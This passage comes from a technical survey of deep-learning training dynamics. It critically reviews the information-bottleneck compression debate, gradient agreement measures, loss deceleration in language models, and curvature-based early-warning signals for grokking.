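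Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby also saw the ratio level off in every layer, and interpreted this to mean that relevant information was flowing through the layers at a constant rate. SGD with a constant learning rate η could produce the same pattern, because the noise scale also levels off. In the previous section's one-dimensional example with curvature c, the ratio settles near √(ηc/2).

There is thus good evidence that the gradient signal-to-noise ratio falls, and Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby themselves expected it to fall whenever the training error stops improving. That makes the fall a poor sign of any particular internal change.

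### Do representations compress?

Measuring compression is difficult because an ordinary network doesn't sort its activations into bins. With continuous inputs and no added noise, the mutual information between a layer and its input is generally infinite. With 4,096 distinct inputs, it stays at 12 bits as long as the layer responds at least slightly differently to each. The measured value therefore depends on the bins, as Saxe and colleagues found when they repeated the experiment:

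| Neurons | Bins | Information about the input in hidden layers |
|---|---|---|
| tanh | 30 equal bins | Rises, then falls |
| tanh | Narrower bins near −1 and 1 | No compression in most layers |
| tanh | Full machine precision | Stays at 12 bits in most layers |
| ReLU | 100 equal bins | Only rises |

Saturation explains the compression measured with equal-width bins. As weights grow, more of a tanh neuron's outputs lie close to −1 or 1. For a normally distributed input with variance 1, about 9% of outputs fall in the two outermost bins when the weight is 1, 87% when it is 10, and 99% when it is 100. At a weight of 100, the neuron has little more than 1 bit of measured information, even though its exact outputs still differ. ReLU outputs have no upper limit, so they keep spreading over more bins as weights grow.

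Adding noise to the activations instead of binning them makes the information finite, but like sharpness, it can still change with the scale of the weights when the function stays the same. In the two-parameter network, if the input and the added noise both have variance 1, the hidden value has ½log₂(1 + a²) bits of information about the input. That is 0.5 bits at (1, 1) and 2.0 bits at the equivalent minimum (4, ¼).

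Defenders of the theory replied that the critics' measurements were also flawed. Shwartz-Ziv (2021; spelled Schwartz-Ziv in the 2017 paper) objected in *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* that Saxe and colleagues had used one set of bins for ReLU networks throughout training, although the range of activations changes greatly between layers and epochs. Chelombiev, Houghton and O'Donnell (2019), in *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks*, used methods that adapt to these changes and found compression in networks without saturating neurons, though the amount varied widely with the random starting weights.

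Shwartz-Ziv also cites Goldfeld and colleagues, who studied noisy networks, where mutual information is finite. They found compression with ReLU neurons and traced it to inputs of the same class forming tighter clusters. This clustering is a meaningful geometric change in the network's representations, and measuring it directly would avoid the arbitrary choice of bins.

Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen (2021), in *Information Bottleneck*, avoided estimating mutual information by training networks whose neurons took only a limited set of values. In every experiment, all layers had a fitting phase and the output layer compressed, but hidden layers compressed only with some activation functions. Saturating neurons may not be enough for compression, because *Information Bottleneck Theory on Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) reports no compression phase in standard convolutional networks, even with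 tanh.

More recent work has not settled the dispute. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes results on both sides, including a 2023 analysis that found both phases in VGG16 trained on CIFAR-10. *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks* (2026) calls the evidence for a compression phase inconclusive and many earlier analyses unreliable. *Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck through Neural Collapse Emergence* (2025) bounds the superfluous information in a representation by how much the representation varies within each class. The network can fit the training set and reduce this variation on different time scales, which could explain a late compression phase without relying on gradient noise.

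Networks can also discard some information during fitting. Saxe and colleagues gave a linear network 30 useful inputs and 70 irrelevant ones. Information about the irrelevant inputs rose and then fell while the network was still learning from the useful ones, but total information about the input didn't fall. Measuring a layer's total information about the input can therefore miss the loss of irrelevant information that the theory describes.

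### Does compression improve generalization?

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby thought that compression largely explains why deep networks don't overfit. Shwartz-Ziv later derived a bound on the gap between training and test error that grows with 2 to the power of the information about the input. When this term dominates, removing one bit tightens the bound as much as doubling the number of training examples. But a looser bound doesn't imply a larger error. Shwartz-Ziv also acknowledges that learning the layers' representations from the same training examples can cause considerable overfitting.

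The experiments show no consistent link between compression and generalization. ReLU and linear networks generalized well without compressing. A tanh network that Saxe and colleagues trained on 30% of the patterns compressed but still overfitted. When Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby trained on only 5% of the patterns, compression also removed information about the label. Chelombiev and colleagues found that more compression was associated with better generalization only in the last layer.

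### Does gradient noise cause compression?

Saxe and colleagues found that tanh networks compressed about as much under full-batch gradient descent, which has no random sampling, as under SGD with one example per step. Noisy updates are therefore not necessary for compression. ReLU networks did not compress under either method, although their gradient signal-to-noise ratio also fell under SGD, so a low ratio is not sufficient for compression.

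The strongest evidence for a link comes from varying the batch size. Shwartz-Ziv dated the switch by the steepest change in the ratio and found that it moved roughly in line with the start of compression. This rules out a one-off coincidence, but falling training error could cause both. As the network fits its examples, the mean gradient shrinks and the growing weights push tanh neurons towards saturation. Changing the batch size could change how long this takes, and so shift both events together.

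Shwartz-Ziv also offered a mathematical argument. It divides a layer's weights into their values at the end of the drift phase and the random movement since then, and treats the effect of the random movement as noise. If the original weights contribute a signal with variance A and the random movement adds noise with variance λ, the signal and the layer's output share at most

½ log₂(1 + A/λ)

bits. With A = 1, this falls from 1.7 bits at λ = 0.1 to 0.5 bits at λ = 1. As λ grows during diffusion, the layer appears to compress.

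The problem is treating the random movement as noise. It is unpredictable to someone who doesn't know how a particular training run turned out. But once the run is over, the weights are fixed and the extra term is another function of the input, so it can preserve information about the input instead of destroying it. Saxe and colleagues had raised the same objection to the 2017 explanation, which also used randomness across training runs to infer uncertainty about the inputs of a single trained network. Together with the full-batch results, this objection makes the causal claim the weakest part of the theory.

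### A rising ratio in physics-informed networks

The idea of gradient phases has reappeared in research on physics-informed neural networks, which learn to solve differential equations. Such a network takes a position in space or time as input and outputs an estimate of the solution there. Its loss measures how badly the estimates violate the equation and any boundary or initial conditions at sample points.

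Anagnostopoulos, Toscano and colleagues (2024), in *Learning in PINNs*, trained six-layer tanh networks on several such problems, including fluid flow in a square cavity and in a mouse brain. They updated the networks with full-batch Adam, but at each step they also computed gradients on separate batches, which they used only for measurement. The ratio of the gradient's mean to its standard deviation across these batches fell early in training, as in the earlier work. It later jumped and levelled off, and test error then fell fastest. They called this third phase "diffusion equilibrium".

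In this third phase, the gradient signal-to-noise ratio rises, whereas the compression theory predicts a fall. The share of saturated neurons jumped during the rise, apparently because gradients pointing in similar directions made the weights grow quickly. Information about the input fell only slightly when measured with bins that adapted to each layer's range. On the Allen–Cahn equation, a standard test problem, the ordinary network became more saturated than one trained with extra weight on points with persistently large errors, but it generalized worse. The reweighted network also reached 10% test error in 10,000 steps, compared with 100,000 for the ordinary one.

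The jump is the closest known example of the step in gradient statistics that the previous section looked for. Test error is measured separately from the ratio, and in the mouse-brain problem, several smaller jumps also coincided with partial drops in test error. However, Anagnostopoulos and colleagues defined the new phase by the jump in the ratio, so the phase's timing isn't independent of the jump. The jump happens alongside the improvement, so it gives little advance warning. Its height also varies between problems. On the Burgers equation, whose solution has a sharp discontinuity, the ratio rose but stayed below 1.

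The optimizer could also produce such a jump, because oscillation at the edge of stability can add a large component to the gradients of all batches and raise the ratio without any new learning. Anagnostopoulos and colleagues saw large oscillations after the jump and suggested a link to this regime. But when they plotted the mean and standard deviation separately for the Allen–Cahn problem, the standard deviation suddenly dropped at the transition. Oscillation alone should raise the mean instead, so a real increase in agreement between batches is more likely in that case. Averaging gradients over successive steps and repeating the runs at several learning rates would test whether oscillation explains the jump in the other problems.

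*Lecture notes on Physics Informed Neural Networks, Neural Operators, and their applications* (2026) reports that the best-performing networks enter the third phase earliest. It also cautions against equating the "noise" in this ratio with the random sampling of SGD. Under full-batch training, the spread between batches doesn't randomly move the weights, so a low ratio indicates disagreement between different parts of the problem rather than diffusion.

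## Do the gradients of different examples agree or conflict at a transition?

The gradient's signal-to-noise ratio falls when the gradients of different examples point in different directions, but it doesn't show which examples conflict. We can find that by comparing their gradients in pairs or groups. If a network replaces memorized answers with a general rule, a training step that helps one example should begin to help others too, so agreement between per-example gradients might change at such a transition.

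### Stiffness, confusion and coherence

A small gradient step on example i alone, with learning rate ε, changes the loss on example j by about −ε gᵢᵀgⱼ. If the dot product gᵢᵀgⱼ is positive, the step lowers the loss on both examples. Fort, Nowak and colleagues (2019), in *Stiffness*, measured this effect with two averages over pairs of different examples. Sign stiffness is the average sign of the dot product, and cosine stiffness is the average cosine of the angle between the two gradients.

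Gradient confusion measures the conflict between the most opposed pair of examples rather than the average conflict. Sankararaman, De and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Neural Network Overparameterization on Gradient Confusion*, defined it as a bound ζ ≥ 0 such that no two examples' gradients have a dot product below −ζ. They proved that, under certain conditions on the loss, SGD with a small constant learning rate quickly reaches a neighbourhood of the minimum, and that the upper bound on the neighbourhood's size grows with ζ.

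Chatterjee and Zielinski (2022), in *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning*, measured coherence as

α = ‖ḡ‖² / average of ‖gᵢ‖²

where ḡ is the mean gradient. This is the loss reduction from one shared step, divided by the reduction if each example could take its own step. It is 1 if all gradients are identical and 1/m if m gradients are perpendicular. Multiplying α by m therefore gives the number of examples, including itself, that a typical example helps.

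Take the three gradients (4, 3), (3, 4) and (0, −1):

| Pair | Dot product | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 24 | 0.96 |
| 1 and 3 | −3 | −0.6 |
| 2 and 3 | −4 | −0.8 |

Sign stiffness is −⅓, cosine stiffness is about −0.15, and the smallest valid confusion bound is 4. The mean gradient is (7/3, 2), so the coherence α is 5/9 and each example helps about 1.7 of the three. Stiffness suggests conflict while coherence suggests agreement because the short third gradient counts as much as the others in a cosine but has little effect on the mean. The two measures can therefore give different results late in training, when some examples have much smaller gradients than others.

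*Extreme Memorization via Scale of Initialization* (2020) says that cosine stiffness and confusion take about n² comparisons for n examples, while measures based on the mean take n. But the average cosine can also be computed in one pass, by scaling each gradient to length 1, adding them up, and comparing the squared length of the sum with n. Only the sign and worst-pair measures need every pair.

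Coherence α equals 1/(1 + N), where N is the simple noise scale, so over a whole network the two contain the same information. Measuring agreement adds information only if one compares particular pairs or groups of examples, or particular layers.

### The coherent-gradients account of generalization

Chatterjee (2020), in *Coherent Gradients*, proposed that networks that could memorize their data often generalize instead because the gradients of different examples agree. The mean gradient is strongest in directions that many examples share, so the parameters move fastest in those directions. Removing one example would eliminate a direction that only it supports but would barely change a shared one, so what the network learns in shared directions is likely to hold for new examples.

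Chatterjee and Zielinski illustrate this with a linear model and four training examples. Each example has its own feature and one shared by all four. The shared feature's component of the mean gradient is four times as large as any other, and each example helps the equivalent of 2.5 examples, including itself. Without the shared feature, the gradients are perpendicular and each example helps only itself. The model can fit both datasets, but it generalizes only from the one with the shared feature.

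To test the idea on real data, Chatterjee trained a network on handwritten digits after shuffling 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the labels. The network eventually fitted every version, but it learned more slowly with more noise, and it learned correctly labelled examples before wrongly labelled ones. Chatterjee also split each step's loss reduction between the two groups by taking the dot product of each group's summed gradient with the total gradient. With 25% or 50% noise, the correctly labelled examples contributed more at first, then the wrongly labelled ones overtook them. This crossover disappeared when Chatterjee randomly reassigned examples to the two groups. With 75% noise there was no crossover, because there were so many wrongly labelled examples.

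At the crossover, training shifts from learning a rule to memorizing exceptions, roughly the reverse of grokking. Group-level gradients can therefore contain information that is lost in the total gradient norm. However, Chatterjee could define the groups only because the experiment had created them, and estimated their contributions from 400 examples and 600 weights.

Stronger evidence comes from changing how the gradients are combined. Chatterjee and Zielinski trained an image classifier on ImageNet after replacing half the images with random noise. For each parameter, they used the median of the gradients from three small batches instead of the average. The median suppresses directions that only one batch supports. The network learned the real images but not the noise, whereas with averaging it memorized both. On the unmodified images, the median narrowed the gap between training and test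 accuracy only from 47 to 43 percentage points. Directions with little support across batches are therefore important for memorizing noise but explain little of the gap in ordinary training.

### Why coherence rises and falls

Chatterjee and Zielinski also tracked coherence through training, using samples of 50,000 images. In the classifier ResNet-50, each real image helped about 40 others when coherence peaked and about 20 while the loss was falling. Each random-noise image usually helped fewer than five. But coherence rose and then fell on both kinds of data, so a peak in coherence doesn't show that a network is learning a general rule.

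The height of the peak isn't a reliable sign either. In AlexNet, an older classifier, the peak for random images also reached 40, though the peak for real images was more than twice as high. The difference was clearer in individual layers. In the first layer, the gradients of random images were almost perpendicular to each other, while those of real images agreed. The average over the whole network didn't show this because coherence was high in the later layers.

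Coherence falls partly because the network finishes fitting the examples that have most in common. Suppose a fraction r of m examples is still unfitted, with coherence α_u, and the fitted examples have small gradients that are perpendicular to one another and to the gradients of the unfitted examples. Chatterjee and Zielinski show that the coherence of all m examples is then at most rα_u + 1/m. As r shrinks, this bound approaches 1/m, the coherence of perpendicular gradients.

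*Towards understanding deep learning with the natural clustering prior* (Carbonnelle, 2022) argues that the original account holds only at the start of training, and that a few hard examples can strongly influence the gradient after that. Carbonnelle trained a small network on two classes, each with 15 clusters, and called an example hard if noise made it resemble the opposite class more than its own. The total loss on hard examples rose in the first few steps, which suggests that their gradients conflicted with the majority's. By about the sixth step, the hard examples contributed as much to the total loss as the easy ones.

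At about the same time, individual neurons began to separate clusters within a class, which didn't happen when the data contained less noise. So when different examples begin to dominate the gradient, the network may also be changing internally. However, Carbonnelle inferred each group's influence on the gradient from its measured share of the loss.

Fort and colleagues found another possible sign of a change in what networks learn. In their image classifiers, stiffness within a class was high early in training, and stiffness between classes rose as the networks learned. Both fell towards zero once overfitting began. For pairs of training images, fitting alone could explain much of this fall. If n gradients have equal lengths and their mean is zero, the average cosine between pairs is −1/(n − 1), or about −0.002 for the 500 or so images in a typical measurement.

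The same fall between pairs of validation images is harder to explain this way, because training doesn't drive their mean gradient to zero. This fall is therefore better evidence that the network had begun to learn details that don't transfer between images. But Fort and colleagues found that, at the same training loss, stiffness was positive only between more similar images when the learning rate was higher. Comparisons between runs therefore need the same learning rate.

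Amarel, Hengartner and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization vs. Memorization in Autoregressive Deep Learning*, applied a related measure to networks that predict fluid flow one frame at a time. They examined how a gradient step on one frame would affect predictions at other times. The same physical law applies to every frame, so if a network had learned that law, a step that improved its predictions at one time should also improve them at distant times. In both architectures they tested, the effect faded quickly as the time gap grew, and it was negligible between flows with different kinds of starting conditions.

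The decay in this study is over simulated time, not training time. Amarel and colleagues saw it throughout training, so they did not find a transition. They also showed that a network can predict single frames well while its gradients transfer poorly, so low prediction error alone doesn't imply a shared rule.

### Loss deceleration in language models

Mircea and colleagues give the most detailed account of gradient conflict during language-model training. They trained six models with 14 to 472 million parameters and added the published loss curves of OLMo 1B and 7B. To locate the slowdown, they fitted two power laws with a smooth bend between them. The fitted exponents show how much the loss falls each time the number of steps doubles:

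| Model | Step at bend | Loss at bend | Fall per doubling before | Fall per doubling after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 5,900 | 4.05 | 11% | 0.9% |
| 144M | 6,000 | 3.25 | 14% | 1.6% |
| 472M | 4,600 | 3.16 | 15% | 2.4% |
| OLMo 1B | 3,700 | 2.86 | 17% | 2.3% |
| OLMo 7B | 4,600 | 2.64 | 18% | 3.6% |

A cut in the learning rate can't explain the bend in the six smaller models, because their rate was constant after step 2,000. The schedule may still affect when the bend occurs. Mircea and colleagues suspect that OLMo 7B slowed later than OLMo 1B because its warmup lasted 5,000 steps instead of 2,000.

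Their explanation is "zero-sum learning", in which improving the predictions of some tokens makes others worse. If Δℓᵢ is the change in loss on token i between two checkpoints, they define destructive interference as

D = 1 − |Σ Δℓᵢ| / Σ |Δℓᵢ|

If one token's loss falls by 3 and another's rises by 1, for example, D is 1 − 2/4, or 0.5. D is 0 if all losses move in the same direction and 1 if the changes cancel completely. With M as the average size of the changes, ignoring sign, the change in total loss is exactly

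|ΔL| = M(1 − D)

The slowdown could therefore come from smaller changes on each token, more cancellation, or both. During deceleration, M fell from 0.75 to 0.5, which reduces the improvement 1.5-fold. D rose from 0.5 to 0.95, so 1 − D fell from 0.5 to 0.05, a tenfold reduction. Cancellation accounts for most of the slowdown, though this calculation doesn't show what caused the cancellation.

### Do opposing gradients cause the cancellation?

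For a small enough update Δθ, the loss on token i changes by about Δθᵀgᵢ, where gᵢ is that token's gradient. If this first-order approximation holds, the cancellation must come from how the gradients line up with the update. To test the approximation, Mircea and colleagues moved each checkpoint's parameters along its next update and recorded the loss on every token. The linear approximation at the starting point predicted the actual changes well, with a correlation close to 1 after deceleration. The cancellation therefore doesn't come mainly from updates overshooting the minimum for some tokens.

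They then measured interference in the gradients themselves, applying the formula for D to each parameter and averaging the results. In the three-gradient example, the first parameter's slopes are 4, 3 and 0, which don't conflict, so D is 0. The second parameter's slopes are 3, 4 and −1, so D is 1 − 6/8, or 0.25. The average is 0.125.

Computing exact gradients requires a separate backward pass for each token, which makes the measurement take about 1,000 times as much computation. Mircea and colleagues used a proxy that splits each layer's gradient by position in the text. The parts add up to the true gradient, but the part for one position can include that position's effect on the loss of later tokens. They compared the proxy with exact gradients in models of up to 144 million parameters. Outside the embedding layers, both measurements approached complete interference during deceleration,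 although the proxy gave lower values.

Interference can be high without most pairs of gradients pointing in opposite directions. If the slopes of 10,000 tokens are drawn independently from a bell curve centred on zero, interference is about 0.99. A rise towards 1 may therefore mean only that the mean gradient has become small compared with its spread, which the noise scale also measures.

The distribution of gradient agreement across parameters can be more informative than its average, as with the layers of AlexNet. Larger models had higher average gradient interference but less cancellation between tokens' losses after the bend. Mircea and colleagues attribute this to larger models having more parameters on which tokens' gradients still agree.

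### Does the conflict come before the slowdown?

Measured interference depends on how far apart the checkpoints are. Mircea and colleagues saved checkpoints at power-of-two steps and compared each with the next, so the measurements around the bend came from steps 4,096 and 8,192. In the main results, interference began to rise just before deceleration and approached its maximum during it. In a smaller set of runs with measurements 1,000 steps apart, it rose sooner. Longer gaps lowered interference, as one would expect if part of each token's change is random and averages out over time.

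When measured over a single update, interference on held-out text peaked well before the bend. On the batch used for the update, it rose until the bend and then fell, especially in larger models. Conflict between examples could therefore give early warning of the slowdown, but only if the measurement interval is fixed in advance.

The bend may overlap with the formation of induction heads. In the six smaller models it came after about 2.3 to 3 billion tokens, roughly when the heads began to form in Olsson and colleagues' models. Testing for induction heads at closely spaced checkpoints would show whether the two coincide.

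### Sharpness peaks before the bend

Mircea and colleagues measured curvature by fitting a parabola to the loss along the next update. This sharpness peaked and began to fall before deceleration. The loss was therefore becoming flatter by then, which counts against progressive sharpening as an explanation for the conflict between tokens. They had considered this explanation because sharpening could make steps overshoot for some tokens.

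The early peak may still come from the optimizer, because the learning rate was rising during the first 2,000 steps.

This result may be compatible with the long rise of critical sharpness in OLMo-2 7B, because the peak falls within the first few billion tokens and OLMo-2's rise came later, after an early drop.

The parabola also gives the curvature per unit of distance, while critical sharpness is roughly the curvature divided by the slope. If the curvature halves and the slope falls tenfold, critical sharpness rises fivefold, so the two measures can move in opposite directions in the same model, particularly when progress slows.

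### Agreement during grokking

No study appears to have measured stiffness, confusion or coherence throughout a grokking run. *Grokking modular arithmetic* (2023) plots gradient norms next to training and test accuracy, but norms don't show whether the gradients of different examples agree. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) cites work in which amplifying the slowly varying part of the gradient made grokking more than 50 times faster. That result concerns agreement between successive steps, not between examples.

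The closest evidence comes from Mohamadi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Why Do You Grok?*, who studied modular addition. With squared error and a single output, the dot product of two examples' gradients is

gᵢᵀgⱼ = eᵢeⱼKᵢⱼ

where eᵢ and eⱼ are the errors on the two examples and Kᵢⱼ, an entry of the neural tangent kernel, is the overlap between the gradients of their outputs. Early in training, K stays nearly constant, and agreement changes only through the errors. Mohamadi and colleagues found that two-layer networks and simple transformers leave this regime only after they have overfitted. The overlaps therefore change in the period when agreement between examples might rise, but a change in K could raise it, lower it or leave its average the same.

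*Extreme Memorization via Scale of Initialization* finds that some changes to the starting weights reduce both generalization and the alignment between gradients of examples in the same class. The scale of the starting weights also affects grokking, so a network that is slow to grok might start with poor alignment. But comparing separately trained networks can't show whether alignment changes when one of them groks.

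Weight decay complicates a direct measurement of gradient agreement. Under SGD with weight decay of strength λ, the parameters θ stop moving when the mean gradient ḡ equals −λθ, so ḡ doesn't vanish even after the network has fitted its training data. The gradients of different examples may then agree only because larger weights would make the network more confident. It would be best to remove each gradient's component along θ before comparing the gradients.

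Addition modulo 97 has 9,409 possible input pairs, few enough to compute every gradient at each checkpoint. Cosine stiffness between training pairs and unseen pairs would show whether the network had begun to learn something that transfers. But it requires the answers to the unseen pairs, as the test loss does, so it would be useful as a warning only if it rose before the test loss fell. Stiffness among the training pairs doesn't require those answers, and comparison with a network trained on randomly assigned answers would show how much of any rise comes from fitting the training data.

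## Does curvature give early warning of grokking?

Several studies have tracked curvature through grokking runs. Most use the task on which Power and colleagues first reported grokking in 2022. A small transformer learns arithmetic modulo a prime, usually 97, from about half of the possible problems and is tested on the rest. *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens* (Notsawo, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) used a transformer with two layers and about 400,000 parameters. In one of its runs on addition, training accuracy was close to perfect within 300 steps, while accuracy on unseen sums took about 7,000 steps to catch up.

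This delay makes grokking a good test of forecasting, because it leaves thousands of steps in which a statistic could signal the coming transition. It is clear when the transition happens, and the runs are small enough to repeat hundreds of times. Runs that never grok are harder to identify, because a network that hasn't generalized by the last step might still do so later. Notsawo and colleagues estimated how long grokking takes for each amount of training data, then allowed another 1,000 steps before concluding that a run would not grok.

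### Oscillations in the early loss

Notsawo and colleagues looked for a predictor of grokking in the first 400 training steps. They filtered the slow trend out of the training loss and measured the variance of what remained. Over a grid of learning rates and weight-decay strengths, the pattern of this variance resembled that of validation accuracy after 10,000 steps.

The method predicts whether a network will grok but not when, and it comes without an alarm threshold or an error rate. Learning rate and weight decay affect both the oscillations and the chance of grokking, so these settings alone might predict grokking equally well. High learning rates could also increase the oscillations without producing grokking.

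They also tracked the largest and smallest Hessian eigenvalues. For most of training, the largest was high and the smallest was close to zero. Both changed abruptly at "slingshots", sudden instabilities that occur with adaptive optimizers, and the smallest became clearly negative only then. On a plateau near a saddle, by contrast, negative curvature is present throughout. The eigenvalues therefore reflected the optimizer's instabilities and did not signal that grokking was approaching.

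### Taking two steps in both orders

Xu (2026), in *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking*, measured curvature indirectly, with a statistic called the commutator defect:

1. Starting from the current parameters, take a gradient step on mini-batch A, then one on mini-batch B.
2. Return to the starting point and take the two steps in the opposite order.
3. Divide the distance between the two endpoints by the product of the lengths of the first steps on A and B.

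If the loss has no curvature, the first step doesn't change the gradient for the second, and both orders lead to the same place. Otherwise, for small steps, the defect is approximately

D ≈ ‖H_B g_A − H_A g_B‖ / (‖g_A‖ ‖g_B‖)

where g and H are each batch's gradient and Hessian. One measurement needs four gradients and no Hessian-vector products. Xu took the median of nine measurements at each checkpoint.

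D depends on more than curvature. If the two batches have the same gradient and the same Hessian, D is zero however sharp the loss is, so D partly measures disagreement between batches. It also grows when gradients shrink. For example, if the batches have losses ½h(x − 1)² and ½h(x + 1)², both with curvature h, then D = 2/|x² − 1|, which doesn't depend on h. D rises from 0.25 at x = 3 to about 9.5 at x = 1.1 with no change in curvature. Gradients usually shrink as a network memorizes its training data, so part of D's growth could come from memorization. Plotting the gradient norm beside D would help to show how much.

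### How early is the alarm?

Xu trained a transformer with 290,000 parameters on six arithmetic operations modulo 97. With a weight decay of 1, it grokked four of them but not the other two. The rule raised an alarm when the defect exceeded both 20 and ten times its early value. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, also by Xu, applies the same rule to two other tasks. In SCAN, a network translates commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. In the Dyck task, it tracks how deeply brackets are nested, after training on only 50 sequences.

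| Task | Runs that grokked | Runs with an earlier alarm | Lead time in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modular arithmetic, learning rate 0.001 | 12 | 12 | 600 to 1,600 |
| SCAN, five learning rates | 12 | 11 | 800 to 112,000 |
| Dyck, six learning rates | 15 | 14 or 15 (the paper gives both) | 200 to 65,000 |

Xu also trained the arithmetic networks at six learning rates, for a total of 108 runs. The lead time was 95% of the time to grokking at the lowest rate and 24% at 0.003, where the whole process took under 1,000 steps. Xu fitted a power law between lead time and time to grokking, using the 43 grokking runs with a detectable alarm. Of the 108 runs, 72 used the four operations that grok, and Xu reports that these operations grokked at every rate. The rule therefore apparently gave no detectable alarm in about 29 of these runs.

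The power law can't forecast grokking, because it takes the time to grokking as its input. The close fit is also partly automatic, because if an alarm always comes near the start of training, its lead time nearly equals the time to grokking.

In the individual Dyck runs, the alarm gave little information about when grokking would occur. At a learning rate of 0.001, it came at step 200 for all three seeds, but *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* lists grokking at steps 2,900, 4,400 and 7,500. At 0.0001, alarms at steps 1,000, 9,000 and 13,500 preceded grokking at steps 44,000, 32,000 and 29,000 respectively, so the run with the earliest alarm grokked last.

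The defect also gives false alarms, as Xu acknowledges. In the two operations that never grokked, it grew 30- to 50-fold, well past the tenfold threshold. It grew at least 500-fold in the operations that did grok, but the early curves overlap, so this difference is visible only in hindsight. The two failed operations may also have partly generalized, since Xu says only that their test accuracy never exceeded 78%.

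### Does the defect help to cause grokking?

Xu tested this by pushing the arithmetic networks along the direction in which the two endpoints differ. The pushes had no effect, and all 27 runs generalized at around step 3,200. On the Dyck task, a single large push halved the time to grokking. On SCAN, repeatedly adding small amounts of noise shortened that time by about a third, but a large push prevented grokking within the training budget.

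In the opposite test, Xu weakened the part of the gradient outside a 16-dimensional subspace, chosen to contain the main directions of an earlier run's path. Removing all of that part prevented grokking in all 12 arithmetic runs, but so did confining the gradient to a random 16-dimensional subspace. Weakening it by 75% delayed grokking by 600 to 800 steps, while doing the same with a random subspace made almost no difference.

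That last control is weak because nearly all of the gradient lies outside a random subspace. The treatment therefore shrinks the whole gradient by about the same factor, and Adam's updates depend little on the gradient's overall scale. The experiments show that grokking needs movement in many directions, but they don't isolate the role of curvature.

### Update spectra and weight decay

*Spectral Edge Dynamics* (Xu, 2026) derives its statistic from the parameter updates. Xu takes three to ten successive updates between checkpoints and finds the eigenvalues of the matrix of their pairwise dot products. The gap between the second and third eigenvalues shrank before grokking in all 24 runs with weight decay, but in only one of the 24 runs without it.

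These counts can't separate grokking from weight decay. Every run with weight decay grokked and almost no run without it did, so any statistic that responds to weight decay would score about as well. Weight decay could also change the spectrum directly, because it adds a pull towards zero that is nearly the same in successive updates. The exceptional control eventually grokked, and it is the only one of the 48 runs that supports a link with grokking itself. The gap also shrank in the SCAN and Dyck controls, but gradually, so the count depends on how a sharp decline is defined.

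Weight decay is hard to remove from this kind of experiment. In *A Hessian View of Grokking in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues found that high weight decay was essential for grokking in their runs. Varying the strength of weight decay is more informative than switching it off, and *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking* (Xu, 2026) does this in up to 90 runs on combined arithmetic tasks. But Xu alone produced all of these results on the commutator defect and update spectra, using similar code and alarm rules, so they are not independent replications.

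### Data splits that never grok

A better control keeps weight decay fixed and prevents grokking in another way. In *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking*, Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2026) did this by changing only which sums the network trains on. Since a + b equals b + a, a random half of the sums includes at least one version of about 75% of the distinct pairs. Tian and colleagues instead put both versions of each pair on the same side of the split, so a training set of the same size covered only 50% of the pairs.

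Their networks grokked with random splits even without weight decay, but with symmetric splits, validation accuracy stayed low in all ten runs of 150,000 passes over the data. Grokking returned when they kept only 60% of the pairs together.

Three common indicators of grokking did not clearly distinguish the two cases. Slingshot spikes still appeared in the training loss. Concentration of the network's Fourier components in a few frequencies is a known sign of the general solution, and some components still stood out, though less than in a grokked network. The number of training examples, which other researchers had treated as the critical quantity, was unchanged.

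Tian and colleagues did not measure Hessian eigenvalues or the commutator defect, but their splits could still serve as a control for both. If the defect grew just as much under a symmetric split, its growth would reflect memorization rather than progress toward a general solution.

The symmetric splits may block grokking only under some training settings. Notsawo and colleagues' description suggests that they counted a + b and b + a as a single example. Half of their data would then also cover only half of the distinct pairs, yet their networks generalized, usually with a weight decay of 1. The defect is therefore worth measuring on symmetric splits at several strengths of weight decay.

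### Do networks become flatter when they grok?

Independent measurements differ even on whether curvature rises or falls. *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not* (2025) tracks "relative flatness", a curvature measure that accounts for the size of the weights and is lower in flatter regions. Averaged over three seeds, the measure stayed high during memorization and dropped sharply near the start of generalization, so the drop gives little or no warning.

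*Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) reports the opposite trend. Between 500 and 5,000 passes over a modular arithmetic dataset, test accuracy rose substantially while training loss hardly changed. Over the same period, the volume of the low-loss region around the parameters shrank, which means the solution became sharper. The scale of the weights may explain part of the disagreement, because it affects curvature in normalized layers even when the network's function stays the same. A measure that accounts for weight size can cancel this effect.

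*Do Flatter Minima Drive Better Generalization?* (Harwani, 2026) tested the effect of flatness directly by using sharpness-aware minimization, which steers training towards flatter regions by computing each gradient at a nearby point where the loss is higher. Harwani trained one- and two-layer transformers on modular addition with five seeds per setting, and estimated sharpness with 50 Lanczos steps. Sharpness-aware minimization alone produced much flatter networks that still only memorized the training data. Combined with weight decay, it made grokking happen up to four times earlier, measured in epochs. A fall in sharpness can therefore be a false alarm, although flatness may speed up a transition that other conditions already allow.

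A small theoretical example shows why curvature may not distinguish memorizing from generalizing. Harwani constructed two networks that fit the same data, one that memorizes, with a separate neuron for each training example, and one that generalizes, with neurons that respond to patterns many examples share. In both networks, exactly one neuron is active for each input and the gradient of the output has the same length, so their Hessian traces are equal. With enough training examples, the generalizing network has smaller weights in total, so weight decay favours it.

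### Scoring warnings as forecasts

Howe (2026) objects in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* that earlier researchers had not scored their warning signs as forecasts. Howe used 466 grokking runs on modular arithmetic and handwritten digits, and accepted an alarm rule only if it went off in at most 5% of the runs that never generalized. On digits, a combination of features gave a median warning of 10,400 steps, or 60% of the delay. On modular arithmetic, some networks learned relevant structure but could not generalize, and no forecaster met the 5% limit.

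One of Howe's own candidates, a spectral statistic that needed no labels, initially gave 34,200 steps of warning but then failed a preregistered confirmation. It raised false alarms on new runs, and it had largely been detecting the interventions Howe used to shift the timing of grokking. Weight decay could confound the update-spectrum gap in the same way.

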